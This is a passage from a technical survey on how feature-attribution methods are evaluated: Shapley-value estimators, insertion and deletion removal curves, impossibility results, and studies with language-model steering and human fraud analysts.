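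ExplainerPFN's datasets also have 4 to 10 features, but for a different reason. Fonseca and Stoyanovich kept only datasets with 3 to 14 features to match the method's training. The computation of exact Shapley values need not have limited them to so few, since TreeSHAP can compute these values for their random forests with many more features.

In tests on 950 artificial datasets with 2 to 20 features, the Pearson correlation between ExplainerPFN's output and the reference Shapley values tended to fall as features were added. The number of rows mattered less. This is better evidence than a comparison of unrelated real datasets, because the same procedure generated all the artificial datasets. But the random graphs behind the training data had only 2 to 10 nodes, so some of the decline may come from testing ExplainerPFN on wider tables than it was trained on. Training it on wider tables would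 help to separate that effect from the difficulty of having more features.

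## Removal curves and the area under them

Computing reference Shapley values for images takes so many model evaluations that many studies instead use removal curves, which plot the model's output as features are added or removed in order of attributed importance. Jethani and colleagues chose them for FastSHAP's image tests. A removal curve requires only a ranking and the model. With 196 patches, one curve takes at most 197 evaluations, compared with 300,000 or more for each ViT Shapley reference. Researchers can also use removal curves to grade methods that don't estimate Shapley values, such as Grad-CAM.

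### How the curves work

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the two standard curves. The deletion curve takes four steps:

1. Record the probability that the model gives to its predicted class for the full image.
2. Set the highest-ranked pixels that remain to a constant value, such as black, and record the probability again.
3. Repeat until the whole image is black.
4. Plot the probability against the share of pixels removed, and measure the area under the curve (AUC).

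A good ranking makes the probability drop early, so a low deletion AUC is better. The insertion curve starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and restores the original pixels, highest-ranked first, so a high AUC is better.

Petsiuk and colleagues use a blurred background for insertion because restoring pixels on a plain one can create false evidence. For example, an oval patch on grey may look like a balloon. Blurring avoids most of the sharp edges that cause this. They don't use it for deletion because blurring a small region removes too little; a good classifier can often fill in the missing detail from the surroundings.

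Because the replacement rule is part of the value function, the two curves test the same ranking on two different games.

### Exact Shapley values need not win

In the A, B, C game, the Shapley values are 0.4 for C and 0.3 each for A and B, so C, A, B is an exact Shapley order. The table compares it with two other orders. Both curves use the same value function, and straight lines connect the points on each curve.

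| Order | Insertion curve | Insertion AUC | Deletion curve | Deletion AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, A, B | 0, 0.4, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.63 | 1.0, 0.6, 0.6, 0 | 0.57 |
| A, C, B | 0, 0.6, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.70 | 1.0, 1.0, 0.6, 0 | 0.70 |
| A, B, C | 0, 0.6, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.57 | 1.0, 1.0, 0.4, 0 | 0.63 |

The Shapley order is best on deletion, but the order A, C, B does better on insertion. On insertion, it helps to start with the feature that achieves most alone, and A alone gives 0.6 while C alone gives 0.4. On deletion, it helps to start with the feature that the others cannot replace. Removing C from the full set causes a drop of 0.4, but removing A causes none because B is still there. The Shapley value averages a feature's contribution when it is alone, when all the others are present, and in the cases in between, so it need not give the best order for either curve.

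Some studies subtract the deletion AUC from the insertion AUC. This combined score has a closer link to Shapley values. If $T_k$ is the set of the top $k$ features and $T_k^c$ its complement, the difference is

$$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{ins}}-\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{del}}=\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d-1}\bigl[v(T_k)-v(T_k^c)\bigr]$$

Each bracket compares a coalition with its complement, as paired sampling does. In a game without interactions among three or more features, the bracket equals the sum of the Shapley values in $T_k$ minus the sum of the others, so the exact Shapley order gives the highest possible difference. In the A, B, C game, the difference is 0.07 for the order C, A, B; zero for A, C, B; and -0.07 for A, B, C. With four or more features, interactions among three or more of them can make another order give a higher difference, and so can using different replacements for the two curves.

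The AUC of a removal curve also weights features very differently from a Spearman correlation. Suppose one of 100 features accounts for almost all of the output, and an estimate ranks it eleventh but puts the other 99 in the correct order. The Spearman correlation is still above 0.999, but the insertion AUC falls by a tenth of the output. If 90 of the 100 features have no effect and are ranked last, shuffling them among themselves doesn't change either curve, although it can greatly reduce the Spearman correlation.

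### Three meanings of AUC

The literature on attributions uses "AUC" for at least three different things. Besides the area under a removal curve, it can mean the area under a curve that plots an estimator's accuracy against its evaluation budget. That area depends on the range of budgets and the scale of the axis. Suppose two estimators have these rank correlations with the exact values:

| Evaluations | Estimator X | Estimator Y |
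|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 10,000 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

On a linear axis, where most of the width lies above 1,000 evaluations, X has a larger average height than Y (0.91 against 0.87). On a logarithmic axis, Y is slightly higher (0.85 against 0.84). If the curves stop at 1,000 evaluations, Y has the larger average height on either axis.

The third meaning is the area under a classifier's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which is the probability that the classifier gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. By itself, it does not measure attribution quality, but some studies combine it with a removal curve. *WeightedSHAP* (Kwon and Zou, 2022) measures a classifier's ROC AUC after adding each feature, then calls the area under the resulting curve the "Inclusion AUC". *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023)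 describes an ordinary insertion or deletion curve as an ROC curve. An AUC of 0.8 is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which curve it comes from.

### FastSHAP on images

Jethani and colleagues tested FastSHAP with a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, the ten-class set also used for ViT Shapley. They divided each image into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 regions. For 1,000 images, they kept or removed an increasing share of the regions and measured how often the prediction still matched the one for the full image. The exclusion AUC corresponds to deletion and the inclusion AUC to insertion, except that the curves plot the rate of agreement instead of a probability.

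They trained a separate evaluation network to reproduce the model's output from random subsets of pixels, rather than simply blacking out the missing regions. They did this so that incomplete images would resemble the network's training data.

| Method | CIFAR-10: exclusion | CIFAR-10: inclusion | Imagenette: exclusion | Imagenette: inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastSHAP | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.79 |
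| KernelSHAP with surrogate | 0.54 | 0.86 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| KernelSHAP with zeros | 0.64 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.76 | 0.52 | 0.74 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.55 | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.73 |

FastSHAP had the best exclusion AUC on both datasets, although its lead over Grad-CAM on Imagenette was within the margin of error. When Jethani and colleagues plotted log-odds instead of agreement, Grad-CAM was slightly ahead on Imagenette. KernelSHAP with a surrogate, a network trained to handle missing regions, had the best inclusion AUC on both datasets.

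FastSHAP and KernelSHAP with a surrogate both estimate the Shapley values of the same value function, so if both were exact, they would give the same ranking and the same curves. Their results differ, so at least one must contain errors, but we can't tell from either AUC alone which is closer to the exact values.

Jethani and colleagues found KernelSHAP's inclusion score surprising because its attributions looked very noisy. One possible explanation is that the noise scatters the top-ranked regions across the image. A few scattered pieces may be enough to recognise an object, which would raise the inclusion AUC. Removing them would also leave much of the object visible, which would explain the worse exclusion AUC.

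Jethani and colleagues argue that an accurate explanation should do well on both the inclusion and exclusion curves, so they consider FastSHAP the most versatile method. The difference between the two areas (inclusion minus exclusion) supports them. On CIFAR-10 it is 0.36 for FastSHAP and 0.32 for KernelSHAP with a surrogate, and on Imagenette it is 0.28 and 0.21. This is only weak evidence that FastSHAP's ranking is closer to the exact Shapley ranking, because image networks may have strong interactions among many regions, and because the curves measure agreement between predictions rather than the output that the Shapley values divide up.

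The comparison is less fair to KernelSHAP with zeros. It explains how the original network responds to blacked-out regions, but the curves come from a network trained to handle missing regions. Even if KernelSHAP computed the Shapley values exactly, they would describe a different game from the one used in the test.

### WeightedSHAP: when the Shapley order is not the best

Kwon and Zou study how far the Shapley order can be from the best order for a removal curve. They add features in order of absolute attribution and, after each one, measure the gap between the model's full output and its expected output given the features added so far. The sum of these gaps is the area under the prediction recovery error curve (AUP), where lower is better. The value function follows the conditional rule.

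One paper proves an exact formula for a feature's average contribution to coalitions of each size in linear models with normally distributed, correlated features. The formula gives exact Shapley values, so sampling error cannot explain a poor result. The paper applies it to two models with two features each, at two levels of correlation. In all four cases, the Shapley values rank the wrong feature first for some inputs, and this happens for more inputs when the correlation is higher.

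One of the models is $1.5x_1 + x_2$, where the two features have mean zero and a correlation of 0.6. For the input (1, -2), the output is -0.5 and the Shapley values are 2.7 for $x_1$ and -3.2 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ ranks first by absolute size. But knowing only $x_2$ gives an expected output of -3.8, which is off by 3.3, while knowing only $x_1$ gives 2.1, which is off by 2.6. The removal curve is therefore better when $x_1$ is ranked first.

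With two features, ranking them by the size of their last marginal contribution, the change when a feature joins all the others, always gives the best order. The gap left after adding $x_1$ equals $x_2$'s last contribution, so the feature with the larger last contribution should come first.

Last contributions also did better than Shapley values in a simulation with 100 features. At a correlation of 0.6, the average AUP over 100 test inputs was 1.49 for last contributions and 1.65 for Shapley values. However, last contributions were harder to estimate, with an error of 9.23 compared with 6.16 for Shapley values.

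WeightedSHAP is a compromise between the two. The Shapley value weights all coalition sizes equally, while WeightedSHAP uses weights chosen to minimise the AUP or optimise another score the user picks. In the same simulation, its AUP was 0.77, less than half that of Shapley values. This comparison is partly circular, because WeightedSHAP cannot have a worse AUP than the Shapley value if equal weights are among its options.

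Measuring how well the added features predict the true outcome is a more independent test. On a dataset of aerofoil measurements, WeightedSHAP's top ten features gave a mean squared error of 0.53, and the Shapley order did not reach an error that low with any number of features. However, WeightedSHAP drops the efficiency axiom, so its attributions need not add up to the output.

Estimated Shapley values can still do very well on removal curves for real networks. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) removed patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ImageNet photographs and measured the area under the curve, where lower is better. On one version of the VGG16 network, sampled Shapley values scored 4.91. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output backwards through the network, came second with 5.78, and random rankings scored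 8.32. Shapley values also led on another version of VGG16. On a newer network, NFNet-F0, LRP was slightly ahead, with 3.64 against 3.77 for Shapley values, but that gap is within the error bars, partly because the Shapley results cover only 500 images instead of 5,000.

### Optimising the area directly

One can search directly for a ranking that gives a high AUC. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, did this for a language model that classifies sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. They used two scores common in language research. Comprehensiveness is the average drop in the output as words are deleted, and sufficiency is the average gap that remains as words are inserted. These are essentially the deletion and insertion areas measured from the original output, so high comprehensiveness and low sufficiency are good.

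The sentences averaged 19 words, too many to try every order. Zhou and Shah used beam search, which tries each word in first place, keeps the 100 best partial orders, extends each with every remaining word and repeats. The resulting rankings had a comprehensiveness of 0.740 and a sufficiency of 0.020. SHAP scored 0.612 and 0.034, and LIME was slightly better than SHAP on both.

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, so Zhou and Shah checked whether the search had merely exploited their two scores. Its rankings also did well on average on several other metrics and were competitive in tests with known answers. They found no strong sign that the rankings exploited quirks of the model.

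Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, trained a network to produce such rankings in one pass. They believed that nobody had optimised insertion or deletion curves directly before. Zhou and Shah had already come very close, however, and *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) had searched for explanations with the best sufficiency or comprehensiveness at several sizes. The newer method, Ra-NEM, avoids a separate search for each input. Each training step works as follows:

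1. The explainer network gives every pixel of a training image a score.
2. The method adds random noise to the scores, picks a random number $k$ and keeps the $k$ pixels with the highest scores.
3. It replaces the other pixels with black, a blurred version or random values.
4. It runs the model on the result and adjusts the explainer to raise the probability of the class predicted for the full image.

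Because every $k$ is equally likely, the average probability over many steps approximates the area under the insertion curve.

Møller and colleagues tested Ra-NEM on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, scoring each method by insertion AUC minus deletion AUC. Ra-NEM averaged 0.494, compared with 0.422 for RISE (the attribution method Petsiuk and colleagues introduced alongside the curves) and 0.374 for Integrated Gradients. It was best on three networks but fifth on VGG16, where RISE scored 0.139 higher. Training an explainer for the curve does not guarantee the best score on it, because the explainer only predicts a good order for each new image and does not check that order against the model.

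They also tested whether the results depend on the replacement for missing pixels. For a network called ConvNeXt, the scores were:

| Method | Black | Blur | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.466 | 0.261 | 0.429 |
| RISE | 0.267 | 0.198 | 0.266 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.191 | 0.160 | 0.138 |

The methods rank in the same order in every column, but Ra-NEM's lead over RISE shrinks from 0.20 with black replacement to 0.06 with blur. Three methods are too few to show that the order is stable in general. Ra-NEM was also trained with all three replacements, which may have helped it in every column.

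Ra-NEM's scores are meaningful only as a ranking. Møller and colleagues point out that the size of a pixel's score does not measure how much that pixel changes the output, so the scores cannot replace Shapley values where magnitudes matter.

Even an ideal ranking may not give the best set of features at every size. Suppose A alone gives an output of 0.6, B and C each give 0 alone, and B and C together give 1.0. The best single feature is A, but the best pair is B and C. A ranking that starts with A cannot have B and C as its top two, so even the ranking with the best AUC must miss the best set at one of these sizes.

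### F-Fidelity: correcting for unnatural inputs

Removing pixels can produce images unlike any the model saw in training, so the output may drop because the image is strange rather than because important information is missing. An earlier remedy, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), retrains the model on images without the pixels that an explanation ranks highest. But the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. If the pixels removed from dog images always form the outline of a dog, the retrained model can learn to recognise dogs from that shape.

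*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) instead fine-tunes the model once on images with random parts removed. Because these parts are chosen without using the explanations, they cannot leak information from them. The test then removes a random selection of the top-ranked features, never exceeding the share removed during fine-tuning, and measures the drop in accuracy.

The metric was tested on ResNet image classifiers, using explanations from an established method with increasing amounts of noise added to produce six versions with a known order of quality. Each metric's score was the area under its curve as the size of the explanation varied from 5% to 95% of the input. The drop in accuracy after removing important features should get smaller as noise increases, so the Spearman correlation between noise and score should be -1.

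| Metric | CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | CIFAR-100, Grad-CAM | Tiny ImageNet, Grad-CAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain removal | -0.68 | 0.81 | -0.97 |
| ROAR | -0.66 | 0.99 | 0.63 |
| Random partial removal, no fine-tuning | -1.00 | 0.20 | -1.00 |
| F-Fidelity | -1.00 | -0.60 | -1.00 |

For Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100, plain removal tended to give noisier explanations better scores, and ROAR almost completely reversed the correct order. F-Fidelity had the right sign in all three cases but did not recover the full order for Grad-CAM on CIFAR-100. A likely reason for the reversal is that Grad-CAM highlights one compact area, while added noise scatters the removed pixels. Scattered holes may disrupt an ordinary image network more than one large hole does, even if they remove less relevant information.

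The problem occurred only when the test removed the important features. When it kept them and removed the others, all four metrics recovered the correct order in these experiments. Plain removal also worked on film-review sentences, whether the test removed the important words or kept them. Deletion AUCs from image studies that use the original model therefore deserve the most caution.

After fine-tuning, the removal curves describe the fine-tuned model rather than the original. If the two models rely on different features, a faithful explanation of the original could score badly.

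### Similar scores, different rankings

Levi-Yosefi, Agmon and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning*, compared removal scores directly with agreement between rankings. Their models make predictions from databases of several linked tables, and the features are columns, with up to 140 in one database. They compared four ways of ranking the columns:

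- Single-column ablation replaces one column with a neutral value and measures the change in predictions.
- Permutation sampling and KernelSHAP both estimate Shapley values.
- Mask learning looks for a small set of columns that is enough to preserve the predictions.

For several values of $k$, they measured how far the predictions moved after removing the top $k$ columns and after keeping only those columns. These measurements are individual points on deletion and insertion curves rather than areas under them. They also measured the similarity of two top-$k$ rankings on a scale from 0 (no columns in common) to 1 (identical).

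Methods with similar rankings generally had similar removal scores, and mask learning often differed on both. A clear exception was a task that predicts how many patients in a clinical trial will suffer serious side effects. For the top 20% of columns, the rankings from KernelSHAP and mask learning had a similarity of only 0.68, yet their removal scores were almost the same. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues explain that different sets of columns can have the same predictive power.

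The two Shapley estimators also disagreed on some tasks, although both appeared to have converged. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues attribute this to the estimators' different methods, but both estimate the same values, so the disagreement must come from remaining sampling error, near-ties or a bias in one of them. Removal scores would not show which ranking was closer to the exact one if the columns ranked differently could substitute for each other.

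The A, B, C game contains an extreme case of this. The orders A, C, B and B, C, A are exact opposites, with a Spearman correlation of -1, but their insertion and deletion curves are identical because A and B are interchangeable.

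## Does agreement with exact Shapley values show that an explanation is faithful?

Exact Shapley values are a stricter reference than removal curves, but a method that matches them is faithful to the model only if the Shapley values are faithful too.

The case for trusting exact Shapley values rests on Shapley's uniqueness theorem. For a given value function, they are the only attributions that satisfy all four axioms, so an estimator that reproduces them has the same justification. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) quotes a 2010 claim that these properties together guarantee that any effect of a feature on the output will appear in its attribution. Critics dispute both the choice of value function and the idea that the axioms capture what users want to know.

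### One model, two exact answers

Take the model $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, and suppose that $x_2$ is an exact copy of $x_1$ throughout the data and that both average zero. The baseline rule with zeros and the conditional rule give these coalition values:

| Known features | Zero baseline | Conditional rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| $x_1$ | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |
| $x_2$ | 0 | $x_1$ |
| Both | $x_1$ | $x_1$ |

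The rules differ only when $x_2$ alone is known. The zero baseline then sets $x_1$ to zero, while the conditional rule sets it to the value of its copy, $x_2$. The exact Shapley values are therefore $(x_1, 0)$ with the zero baseline and $(x_1/2, x_1/2)$ with the conditional rule.

Adding a third feature shows how this affects rank correlation. The model is now $x_1 + x_3$, where $x_3$ is independent of the other two features and also averages zero. For the input (1, 1, 0.7), the exact Shapley values are (1, 0, 0.7) with the zero baseline and (0.5, 0.5, 0.7) with the conditional rule. The Spearman correlation between the two is zero.

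The zero baseline is faithful to the model, which never uses $x_2$, so it correctly gives $x_2$ no credit. The other answer reflects the fact that anyone who knows $x_2$ can predict the output, which matters if $x_2$ is a protected attribute such as race and $x_1$ is a proxy for it. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) describes the choice between the two kinds of rule as a catch-22.

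They object that, under the conditional rule, attributions depend on which columns count as players. If we drop $x_2$ from the players in the example, $x_1$ gets the full 1 and ranks above $x_3$. If we keep it, $x_1$ gets 0.5 and ranks below $x_3$, although the model is the same. Two fairness audits of one model could therefore disagree because only one included a redundant column.

Frye and co-workers proposed averaging only over feature orders in which causes come before their effects, a remedy that Kumar and colleagues discuss. If $x_2$ is a copy made from $x_1$, $x_1$ is always added first and gets all the credit. The method gives up the symmetry axiom, and its result depends on how much the user knows about causes.

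Rules that ignore the links between features run the model on combinations of values that never occur. Slack and co-workers exploited this by building models that discriminate on real data but behave differently on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP generates, so the attributions looked fair. More accurate estimation would not fix this, because exact values for the same rule depend on the same artificial inputs.

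A perfect Spearman correlation with exact Shapley values is evidence of agreement under only one value function, and the same method can have a correlation of zero under another.

### Shares of the output and effects of a change

Kumar and colleagues also criticise the linearity axiom, using an example in which the choice of value function makes no difference. Suppose a model multiplies $d$ independent features, each with mean zero. If any feature is absent, the expected product is zero, so only the full coalition has a non-zero value and every feature gets $f(x)/d$. For two features and the input (10, 0.1), the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5, but adding 0.1 to the second feature doubles the output, while adding 0.1 to the first raises it by only 1%. Because the exact values are all tied, a Spearman correlation with them is undefined.

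The equal split is a reasonable way to divide the output because the output depends on both features being present, but a user cannot tell from it which feature to change.

The same gap appears with a single feature. Kumar and colleagues consider the model $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$, where $x$ is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. At $x = 1$ the output is 2 and the average output is 0, so the Shapley value is 2. A person with this input might conclude that a higher $x$ would raise the output further, but any change in $x$ would lower it.

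Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that such failures are general. They consider a user who must decide, from the attribution alone, which of two behaviours a model has near an input, such as whether its output rises or falls with a feature. They measure the user's success by adding the probabilities of correctly recognising each behaviour, each for the least favourable model. Guessing without the attribution can achieve a sum of 1. No decision rule can guarantee a higher sum if the attribution method satisfies efficiency and a weak form of linearity, as SHAP and Integrated Gradients do.

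For a model with one feature, the Shapley value under the marginal rule is $f(x)$ minus the average output over the data. We can make the function slope up or down near $x$ without changing $f(x)$, then adjust it elsewhere to keep the average the same. The attribution is then identical for both slopes.

The theorem requires background data that extend beyond the neighbourhood of $x$ and a class of models flexible enough to allow this redrawing, which includes neural networks of reasonable size. It does not apply to linear models. Because it is a worst-case result, trained models may behave better than the functions in the proof. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also examined average performance, theoretically for random polynomial models and empirically on eight standard datasets, and found that these methods can fail there too.

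They give a medical example of the inference they consider unsafe. Researchers studying clinical trials had concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values near zero had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival. But a value near zero can also result from effects that cancel each other out.

Their alternative is to define the question precisely and then run the model on changed inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) instead suggests attributing predictions to groups of features. It proves that ordinary attributions can fail even for very simple functions with a single group of correlated features, and it proves a positive result for group attributions.

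### Credit for irrelevant features

Marques-Silva and Huang start from a logical definition of what matters to a prediction. A set of features is sufficient if fixing them at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to some sufficient set that has no unnecessary members.

Their main example has four binary features. The model outputs 1 if $x_1 = 0$ and exactly one of the other three features is 1, and 0 otherwise. For the input (0, 0, 0, 0), the output is 0. Fixing $x_2$, $x_3$ and $x_4$ at 0 guarantees that output, so these three are relevant and $x_1$ is not. But if we average over all possible values of the absent features, the exact Shapley value is 0.172 for $x_1$ and -0.120 for each of the others. The irrelevant feature therefore ranks first by both signed value and absolute value.

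This happens because the Shapley formula includes coalitions in which the other three features are unknown. Learning that $x_1 = 0$ then doubles the expected output from 3/16 to 3/8, since the model never outputs 1 when $x_1 = 1$. Once we know the other three are 0, $x_1$ does not change the output.

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features. An irrelevant feature had a larger absolute Shapley value than a relevant one in about 10% of all combinations of function and input, and ranked first in only 0.16%. Because each function has 16 inputs, the share of functions in which an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one input was higher, at 61.7%. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that such cases exist for any number of binary features, but this does not establish how often they occur in trained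 models.

A relevant feature can also have a Shapley value of zero. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) describes a model that outputs 1 whenever $x_1 = 1$. When $x_1 = 0$, it outputs 1.5 if $x_2 = 1$ and -0.5 if $x_2 = 0$. For the input (1, 1), the output can change only if $x_1$ changes. However, fixing $x_1 = 1$ raises the expected output by 0.25 if $x_2$ is not yet fixed and lowers it by 0.25 if $x_2$ is already fixed at 1. These effects average to zero, so $x_1$ has a Shapley value of zero, while $x_2$ has a value of 0.25.

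Marques-Silva and Huang originally concluded that Shapley values were fundamentally flawed as explanations. The later *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) attributes the flaws only to the value function. Switching to a zero baseline does not solve the problem in the two-feature example, where it gives 0.5 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. The proposed replacement applies the logical definition directly, giving a coalition value 1 if it is sufficient for the prediction and 0 otherwise. *The Explanation Game* (2025) adopts a function of this kind, inspired by those game theorists use to measure voting power. The Shapley values become (0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3) in the four-feature example and (1, 0) in the two-feature one.

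These corrected scores measure how much a feature helps to guarantee a prediction, rather than its share of the output. The examples prove that an estimator can match the usual Shapley values perfectly and still rank an irrelevant feature first. The usual values may still be useful for other purposes, because a feature that is unnecessary for the guarantee can be informative on average.

### Collinear features and retraining

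The most recent impossibility theorem concerns global importance, such as the average absolute SHAP value of a feature over a dataset, and what happens to it when someone trains the model again. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, define three properties of a ranking:

- Faithful: it puts feature $j$ above feature $k$ whenever $j$ has the larger attribution in the model.
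- Stable: it is the same for every model that the training procedure might produce.
- Complete: it ranks every pair of features, with no ties.

They prove that no ranking can have all three properties when features are collinear (strongly correlated). Suppose income and debt-to-income ratio are collinear, and two training runs differ only in their random seed. Income has the larger attribution in one model, and the debt ratio does in the other. A complete ranking must put one of the two first, and a stable ranking must put the same one first for both models, so a ranking that is complete and stable contradicts one model's attributions.

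The proof requires only that two such models exist. Caraker and colleagues surveyed 77 public datasets and found unstable attributions in 68% of them. The size of the effect is harder to predict. For boosted trees with a correlation of 0.9 between features, the simplest version of their theory predicts that one feature will get about 5.3 times as many splits as another in its group. The measured ratios were between 1.3 and 2.5, depending on tree depth.

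Caraker and colleagues stress that the result is not a criticism of SHAP, which they accept as a correct calculation for each model. They call a ranking "faithful" if it follows the attributions, which they take as given. The theorem shows that a ranking can match one model's exact Shapley values perfectly and still depend on the random seed, but it does not establish whether those values describe the model well.

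They propose averaging the importances over many retrained models and accepting ties between interchangeable features. To separate two features, they recommend about $2.71\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$ models, where $\Delta$ is the true gap in importance and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured gap between training runs. That is 11 models if $\Delta$ is half of $\sigma$, and 271 if $\Delta$ is a tenth of $\sigma$. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, so a customer who wants to know why one deployed model rejected an application still needs that model's attributions.

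### Steering a language model

Intervening on a real model can test whether attributions predict what happens when a feature changes. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, from October 2026, does this with GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and sentences from film reviews. The researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the features of a sparse autoencoder to predict whether a sentence is positive, and used SHAP to explain its predictions. They then steered GPT-2 by increasing one feature's activation at the last word of a sentence, and measured how much this changed the likelihood of "wonderful" relative to "awful" as the next word.

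SHAP importance correlated only weakly with the size of the steering effect over 116 features (0.256 with a linear probe and 0.279 with a small neural network). SHAP did no better at predicting the direction of the effect, as the correlations between signed values were -0.05 and -0.16, neither statistically significant. The linear probe's raw weights predicted direction much better, with a correlation of 0.41.

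The SHAP values were exact for the linear probe, but the steering effects came from GPT-2, so comparing the two does not cleanly test whether the SHAP values are faithful to the probe. The probe was about 76% accurate and may use features differently from GPT-2. Even if the steering effects were measured on the probe, they would differ from its SHAP values, much as coefficients differ from Shapley values.

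The 116-feature comparison also averages SHAP values over many sentences, while most attributions in this field explain single predictions. For each of 100 sentences, the researchers switched off features one at a time and compared the effects with that sentence's SHAP values. Among the active features, the correlation between importance and effect size averaged 0.20 for the linear probe and 0.08 for the neural network.

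In a further test, the researchers edited sentences so that the source of the change in sentiment was known. They added a clause expressing a sentiment to a neutral sentence, or deleted a sentence's only emotive word. They then checked whether SHAP ranked the features whose activation had changed above randomly chosen ones. The area under the ROC curve was 0.79 for additions and 0.52 for deletions, where 0.5 is chance. The researchers suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect.

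SHAP, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input agreed much better with one another (rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80 for the neural network) than with the interventions. Agreement among attribution methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them identifies the causes.

### Planting a known cause

Another approach is to train a model in such a way that we know what it must rely on. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, did this with photographs of similar bird species:

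1. Assign the labels at random, so that nothing in the original photographs predicts them.
2. Add an artefact, such as a watermark or a blurred area, to every image with one of the two labels.
3. Train a network, and keep it only if it is more than 95% accurate on new images.
4. Measure the share of total absolute attribution that falls in the region where the artefact can appear.

A network without access to the artefact would be correct about half the time, so a network that passes step 3 must be using it. The region has to be the same for images with and without the artefact, because the artefact's absence is also evidence. Of 100 networks, 70 passed.

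The share in step 4 should be close to 100%, but none of the five attribution methods achieved this consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% in a region that covered 40% of the image on average. Spreading the attribution evenly over the image would have given 40%, so SHAP's average was only about halfway between that and 100%.

The study is five years old and did not compare SHAP's estimates with exact Shapley values. If a network completely ignores the pixels outside the region, the null player axiom gives them exact values of zero under the baseline and marginal rules. The missing 31% may therefore reflect estimation error. It may also reflect real behaviour, since a network can respond to other parts of the image, or to the patches that replace them, without becoming more accurate. Computing exact values for a few large image regions would help distinguish these two possibilities.

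### An audit with human analysts

Even a faithful explanation may not help the person who reads it. In April 2026, Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested whether the usual scores for Shapley explanations predict how people respond to them. Thirty-seven people, five of them professional fraud analysts, completed 3,735 case reviews using five datasets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health. For each case, they saw the model's risk score and, except in a control condition, a chart of the four features with the largest attributions. They decided whether the case was a risk, rated their confidence and marked the explanation as clear or confusing.

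The explanations came from eight value functions, all computed with the same kind of trained explainer and shown in the same format. In the table, precision at 1 measures how often the explainer's top feature matched that of a long KernelSHAP run, and a lower deletion AUC is better. The last three columns are odds ratios, where 1 represents the average over all explanations for the clarity column and the result with no explanation for the confidence and accuracy columns.

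| Value function | Precision at 1 | Deletion AUC | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero baseline | 0.90 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 |
| Mean baseline | 0.83 | 0.19 | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 |
| Uniform random values | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 |
| Marginal | 0.80 | 0.16 | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 |
| Marginal, each feature drawn separately | 0.82 | 0.16 | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 |
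| Conditional | 0.63 | 0.16 | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 |
| Counterfactual | 0.53 | 0.20 | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 |
| Conditional on a range of outputs | 0.90 | 0.18 | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 |

No value function reliably improved accuracy, although standard errors of about 0.2 mean that moderate gains or losses are still possible. Several raised confidence, and the conditional and counterfactual rules and the mean baseline raised it most. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this combination can lead analysts to trust a model more without making better decisions.

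None of the standard scores in the study, such as deletion AUC and sparsity (how much the attribution concentrates on a few features), was positively associated with participants' ratings of clarity or confidence. Participants were less confident with sparser explanations, contrary to the common belief that short explanations are easier to use. Case difficulty was a better predictor. Participants were less confident and found explanations less clear when the model was uncertain, and they made many more mistakes when the model's score was far from the true value.

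More accurate estimates do not seem to have helped participants either. The three value functions with the highest precision at 1 are the three that participants found most confusing, and the zero baseline has the best deletion AUC but the worst clarity. These results do not show that accurate estimates confuse people, because the value functions differ in many other ways. A fair test would vary the accuracy of the estimates for a single value function.

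These results concern usefulness, and a confusing explanation can still be faithful. They also cover only tabular data, four displayed features and short-term use.

### Which uses need more than approximation fidelity

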